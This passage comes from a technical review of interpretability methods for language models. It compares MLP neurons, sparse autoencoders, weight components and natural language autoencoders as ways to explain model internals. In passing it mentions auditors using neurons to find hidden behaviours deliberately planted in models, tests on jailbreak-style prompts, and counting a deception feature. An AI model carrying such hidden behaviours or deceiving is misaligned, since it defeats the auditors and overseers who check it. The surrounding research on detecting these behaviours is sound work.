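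Usefulness is the least helpful criterion when the purpose is to find out what the model itself represents. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a soft-frozen decoder edited facts about cities as well as a trained SAE did, so the two are equally good for editing those facts. But at least one of the two dictionaries must be largely wrong about which features the model uses, and the success of the edits doesn't show which one.

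## Using neurons or free text instead of a learned dictionary

Researchers can avoid choosing between learned dictionaries by using parts the model already has. The most obvious parts are the neurons. Researchers largely gave up on them in 2023, but several studies from 2026 suggest they did so too early.

### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

The neurons in these studies are the hidden units of a model's MLP layers. In most current language models, a neuron computes its activation from two directions, called the gate g and the up direction u:

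a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the layer's input. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The neuron multiplies a fixed output vector, w, by its activation, a, and adds the result to the residual stream. If g · x is 3 and u · x is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If u · x is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron adds a negative multiple of w. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and often describe them separately.

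An MLP layer's neurons therefore fit the definition of a dictionary. The gate and up directions act as the encoder, w is the decoder direction, and the neurons' contributions add up exactly to the layer's output. The researcher doesn't choose a width, a penalty or a random seed, and everyone who studies the same model gets the same neurons, so descriptions of them are easy to share. In November 2026, *The Residual Stream*, the blog of Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of models, announced a release of 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

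Exactness and stability are weak arguments for neurons because any fixed coordinates have both. The individual numbers in the residual stream also rebuild it exactly and don't depend on training a dictionary, but that doesn't make them meaningful. The case for neurons has to rest on sparsity, interpretability and causal effect. Neurons also cover only the MLP layers, and attention layers, which move information between tokens, have no comparable units.

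### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with SAE features as units for tracing one behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The parents", which should continue with "are", not "is". They measured the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one.

For each kind of sentence, they used 300 pairs of examples to rank units by their contribution to this difference. They kept the top units as the circuit, set the others to their average activation, and tested the result on 40 new pairs with two scores:

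faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

completeness = (m_rest − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is the difference between the two verbs' scores. Its value is m_full in the full model, m_none with every unit set to its average, m_circuit with only the circuit's units active, and m_rest with only the other units active. If m_full is 5, m_none is 1, m_circuit is 4.6 and m_rest is 1.2, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and, despite the name, 0 on completeness.

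Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used the numbers in the MLP's output instead of the neurons' activations. Each of those numbers mixes contributions from many neurons. If a neuron with the output vector (0.6, 0.8) has an activation of 5, the output is (3, 4), so one active neuron looks like two active units. In Llama 3.1 8B, one active neuron can look like 4,096 active units. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output numbers.

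The comparison also depended on the ranking method. With integrated gradients, which averages gradients at several points between two versions of a sentence, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. Arora and colleagues then used RelP, which takes a single gradient after replacing the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations suited to the input. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores, and the gap with SAEs closed. The SAE circuits could also include an error term for what the SAE failed to reconstruct, which neuron circuits don't need.

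These circuits are small partly because the task is narrow. Two hundred neurons are enough to choose between "is" and "are" when every other neuron stays at its average, which preserves much of what the sentences have in common, but they would not be enough to write the whole sentence. However, Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern on a task with an intermediate step, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented steps such as going from the city to its state, and steering them changed the model's answer.

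### How many neurons a token needs

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured sparsity for all of a model's predictions at once, using the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In each layer, a router sends every token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons, called experts. For each token, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

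That rise is small compared with those caused by learned dictionaries. The ordinary SAE that Braun and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small raised the loss by 4.6% at just one layer, while Tigges and colleagues pruned every layer. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and the SAE replaced the residual stream, where errors do the most damage.

The damage is also modest when measured in training compute. If ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 0.3, as in the earlier example, raising a loss of 2.0 by 2.9% is equivalent to training with about 36% less compute. Bushnaq put the figure for a typical SAE at 90% or more.

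However, the 92.2% figure leaves out a shared expert, which processes every token and which the researchers did not prune. inneratom-ai (2026) calculated in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that counting the shared expert raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered the share needed for the same loss to 12%.

inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The table shows the four families of dense models, in which every token uses every neuron:

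| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need more neurons, though these make up a smaller share of the total. Across the Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The largest model, which has 62 layers, needs about 4,600 neurons per layer for one token. Karvonen and colleagues suggested an L0 of 50 to 150 for SAEs. By that standard, neurons are a poor way to summarise everything a model does on a token, even if they work well for tracing a single behaviour.

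The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, the strongest activations of expert neurons fell on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens the router had sent to their expert. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. It did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

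### Whether short descriptions fit neurons

Neurons did very badly in early tests of interpretability. Cammarata recalls two results from 2023 in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The median neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

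The recent tests used newer models and better tools. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a description, which they then gave to another model for several tests:

| Task for the model with the description | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Predict the neuron's strong activations token by token | Predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron |
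| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activations than any in a collection of 10 billion tokens |

Like detection scores for learned features, the 95% accuracy can overstate precision. If a neuron is strongly active in 1% of passages, and the judge correctly labels 95% of both active and inactive passages, only about 16% of the passages it labels active will be active.

The second test is stricter than the usual correlation between predicted and true activations, since it gives more weight to errors that affect the model's predictions. If ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.012 and the best possible replacement lowers it by 0.010 from there, predicted activations that lower it by 0.0073 score 73%. The third test shows that a description names something that activates the neuron, but an incomplete description can pass. For the feature that responds to Socrates and Los Angeles,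 a description that mentions only Socrates might produce a very strong activation.

Tigges and colleagues also looked for separate functions within each neuron. They took many activations of each neuron, traced which earlier neurons caused each one and which later neurons it affected, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. One neuron, for example, responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

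Cammarata makes a similar estimate for another model, Qwen3-32B. In preliminary audits, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these shares depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one treats as a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also activates weakly on stories about other voyages and steam engines. Another neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

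Cammarata regards such a chain as reasonable generalisation, which is a fair account of how the neuron developed. But someone who used the neuron to find the letters "iy" would also get passages about home repairs. The same dispute over what counts as one concept arises with learned features. For example, one dictionary had separate features for words starting with "l" and "L".

Setting weak activations aside has some justification. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activation is below the 3rd percentile or above the 97th. A description of only these cases can be useful, but it leaves out the rest of the neuron's behaviour.

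The choice of text also matters, because a description that works on ordinary text may fail on the unusual cases researchers often want to interpret. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that neurons should also be tested on random words, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and prompts whose patterns the model has to learn on the spot.

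Neurons do worse in older image models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Explanations based on principal components were more complete and easier for people to understand.

The age of the model may be part of the reason. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, another early image model. In a version with a different architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions that differed 300-fold in size. Smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger ones had a neuron for each kind. Neurons divide concepts more finely in wider models, much as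 features do in wider dictionaries, but the model's designers, not the person interpreting it, choose its width.

### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs may still have a consistent effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes "John" more likely. An automated description of the text that activates the neuron didn't mention the name.

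To find out what neurons add, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens shows which words a vector in the middle of a model makes the model more likely to produce. For each position in a text, researchers compute a Jacobian, a table of numbers that describes how small changes at one layer affect the model's final activation. They average these tables over many positions, multiply a neuron's output vector by the average, and apply the model's last step to get a score for every token.

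For example, suppose a neuron's output vector is (1, 0). Later layers turn it into (0, 2) at one position and (1, 2) at another, for an average of (0.5, 2). If "boat" has the direction (1, 0) and "John" has (0, 1), the J-lens scores "boat" 0.5 and "John" 2. The logit lens, which skips the later layers, scores "boat" 1 and "John" 0.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens average can be noisy because it weights all positions equally, including some with very noisy gradients. Their improved version, the J++ lens, computes a separate average for each cluster of similar activations and learns how to combine the averages, mostly by discarding the bad clusters.

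Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were spread across neurons, so they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to that fact.

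This is good evidence that neurons have readable effects, but the 2023 tests were about a different question. The "John" neuron has a clear output, yet it is a poor detector of either password crackers or Gospels. The count behind the 1% figure may also miss a second concept that a neuron adds if the J-lens can't read it. In a forum comment, the researcher Pranav Viswanath quotes the developers' estimate that the concepts the lens reveals account for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude, Anthropic's model.

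The same vector can have different effects at different strengths. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four strengths. Hewitt designed the vector to do this, so the result doesn't show that ordinary neurons do the same, but it is a reason to test a neuron at the strengths that occur in practice.

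Neurons were also useful in applied tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add, without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. They worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately altered.

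### Superposition outside the neurons

Readable neurons would not rule out superposition elsewhere in a model. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, or 458,752 in all. They all write to the same residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress concepts in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more and using superposition in both places would create too much interference. A model could use some of its capacity to correct the errors, but Linsefors thinks this would probably not be worthwhile. The argument concerns well-trained models close to full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

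One piece of evidence for superposition in neurons has also weakened. A toy model seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the model's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training task. The advantage disappeared without the mixing.

Other researchers still start from the view that neurons are polysemantic. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, also point out a problem that would remain even if every unit were easy to interpret. The direct connection between two units is the dot product of the earlier unit's output vector and the later unit's input direction. When many units share a small residual stream, some of these products will be large even between unrelated units.

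This interference can add up. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64, positive or negative. As a rough estimate, if 1,000 unrelated neurons each add a vector of length 1, their combined effect on a later neuron's input is typically about √1000/64, or 0.5. A neuron whose output matched that input direction exactly would add 1. Training can produce directions that interfere less than random ones, but a researcher can't assume that the model uses every connection in its weights.

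Neurons show what each MLP layer adds to the residual stream, but not how later layers separate the sum. Someone who wants to know what the stream contains at a given point therefore still needs a dictionary or some other tool.

### Components of the weights

A neuron may also represent only part of a quantity the model uses. In the earlier example based on Chughtai and Bushnaq's argument, the model uses |x|, but a dictionary of neurons lists ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) separately.

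Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues avoid this by looking for components in the weights. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. Training favours a sum in which few components matter on any one input, so that removing the others barely changes the model's output. In the example, the next layer's weights on the two neurons are (1, 1), which form a single component that reads |x|.

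This removes the choice between rebuilding activations and preserving the output, because the components must add up to the model's weights and also account for its behaviour. A pattern in the data that no weight responds to can't become a component. Linsefors cites the method's results as further evidence about superposition, noting that it found fewer active components than the MLP layers have neurons. If the layers held many more mechanisms than neurons, one would expect more components. But the method favours explanations with few components, so the count could be too low if it missed some.

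The researcher still has to decide how strongly to favour few components, how large a change in output to ignore, and which text to use when judging whether a component matters. A component that handles a rare input may look unnecessary if the text never includes that input. People also have to describe each component, which raises the same sampling and scoring problems as describing any other feature.

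### Text in place of a list of features

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic released in May 2026, represent activations as ordinary text instead of using a fixed dictionary. Neuronpedia credits them to Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues. Like an SAE, they have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation into a written description, and the decoder turns the description back into an activation.

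With free text, there is no need to choose a dictionary width or decide in advance whether "red triangle" deserves its own feature. Free text also avoids Bushnaq's problem with the elephant, because the description can include "large", "grey" and "elephant" together and the decoder reads it as a whole. The encoder can write both a general concept and a specific one, so the general concept need not disappear when the specific one is present.

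Text can also describe activity that the J-lens misses. Viswanath split vectors for known concepts into a part that the J-lens can read and a remainder, then added each part separately to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When given the remainder, the model denied that anything had been added, although the remainder still had an effect. Viswanath used natural language autoencoders to describe the remainder in text.

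Good reconstruction doesn't determine the description, because many texts could rebuild an activation equally well, just as many codes did for (3, 4). The encoder might also use "big" for one strength of a concept and "large" for another. The decoder could learn the difference, but a person would read the two words as synonyms. If training rewards only reconstruction, the text may also describe parts of the activation that the model never uses, as an SAE's features can.

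Free-text descriptions also make interventions less direct. A researcher can edit the description, decode the original and edited versions, and add the difference to the activation. But changing one word may alter the decoder's output in ways unrelated to that word, whereas steering with an SAE feature always adds the same vector.

A fixed dictionary also makes counting easier. If a feature stands for deception, a researcher can count how often it is active in a million conversations. With free text, one description might mention "lying", another "hiding the real reason" and a third "telling the user what they want to hear". The researcher still has to draw up a list of concepts and decide which of these descriptions count as deception.
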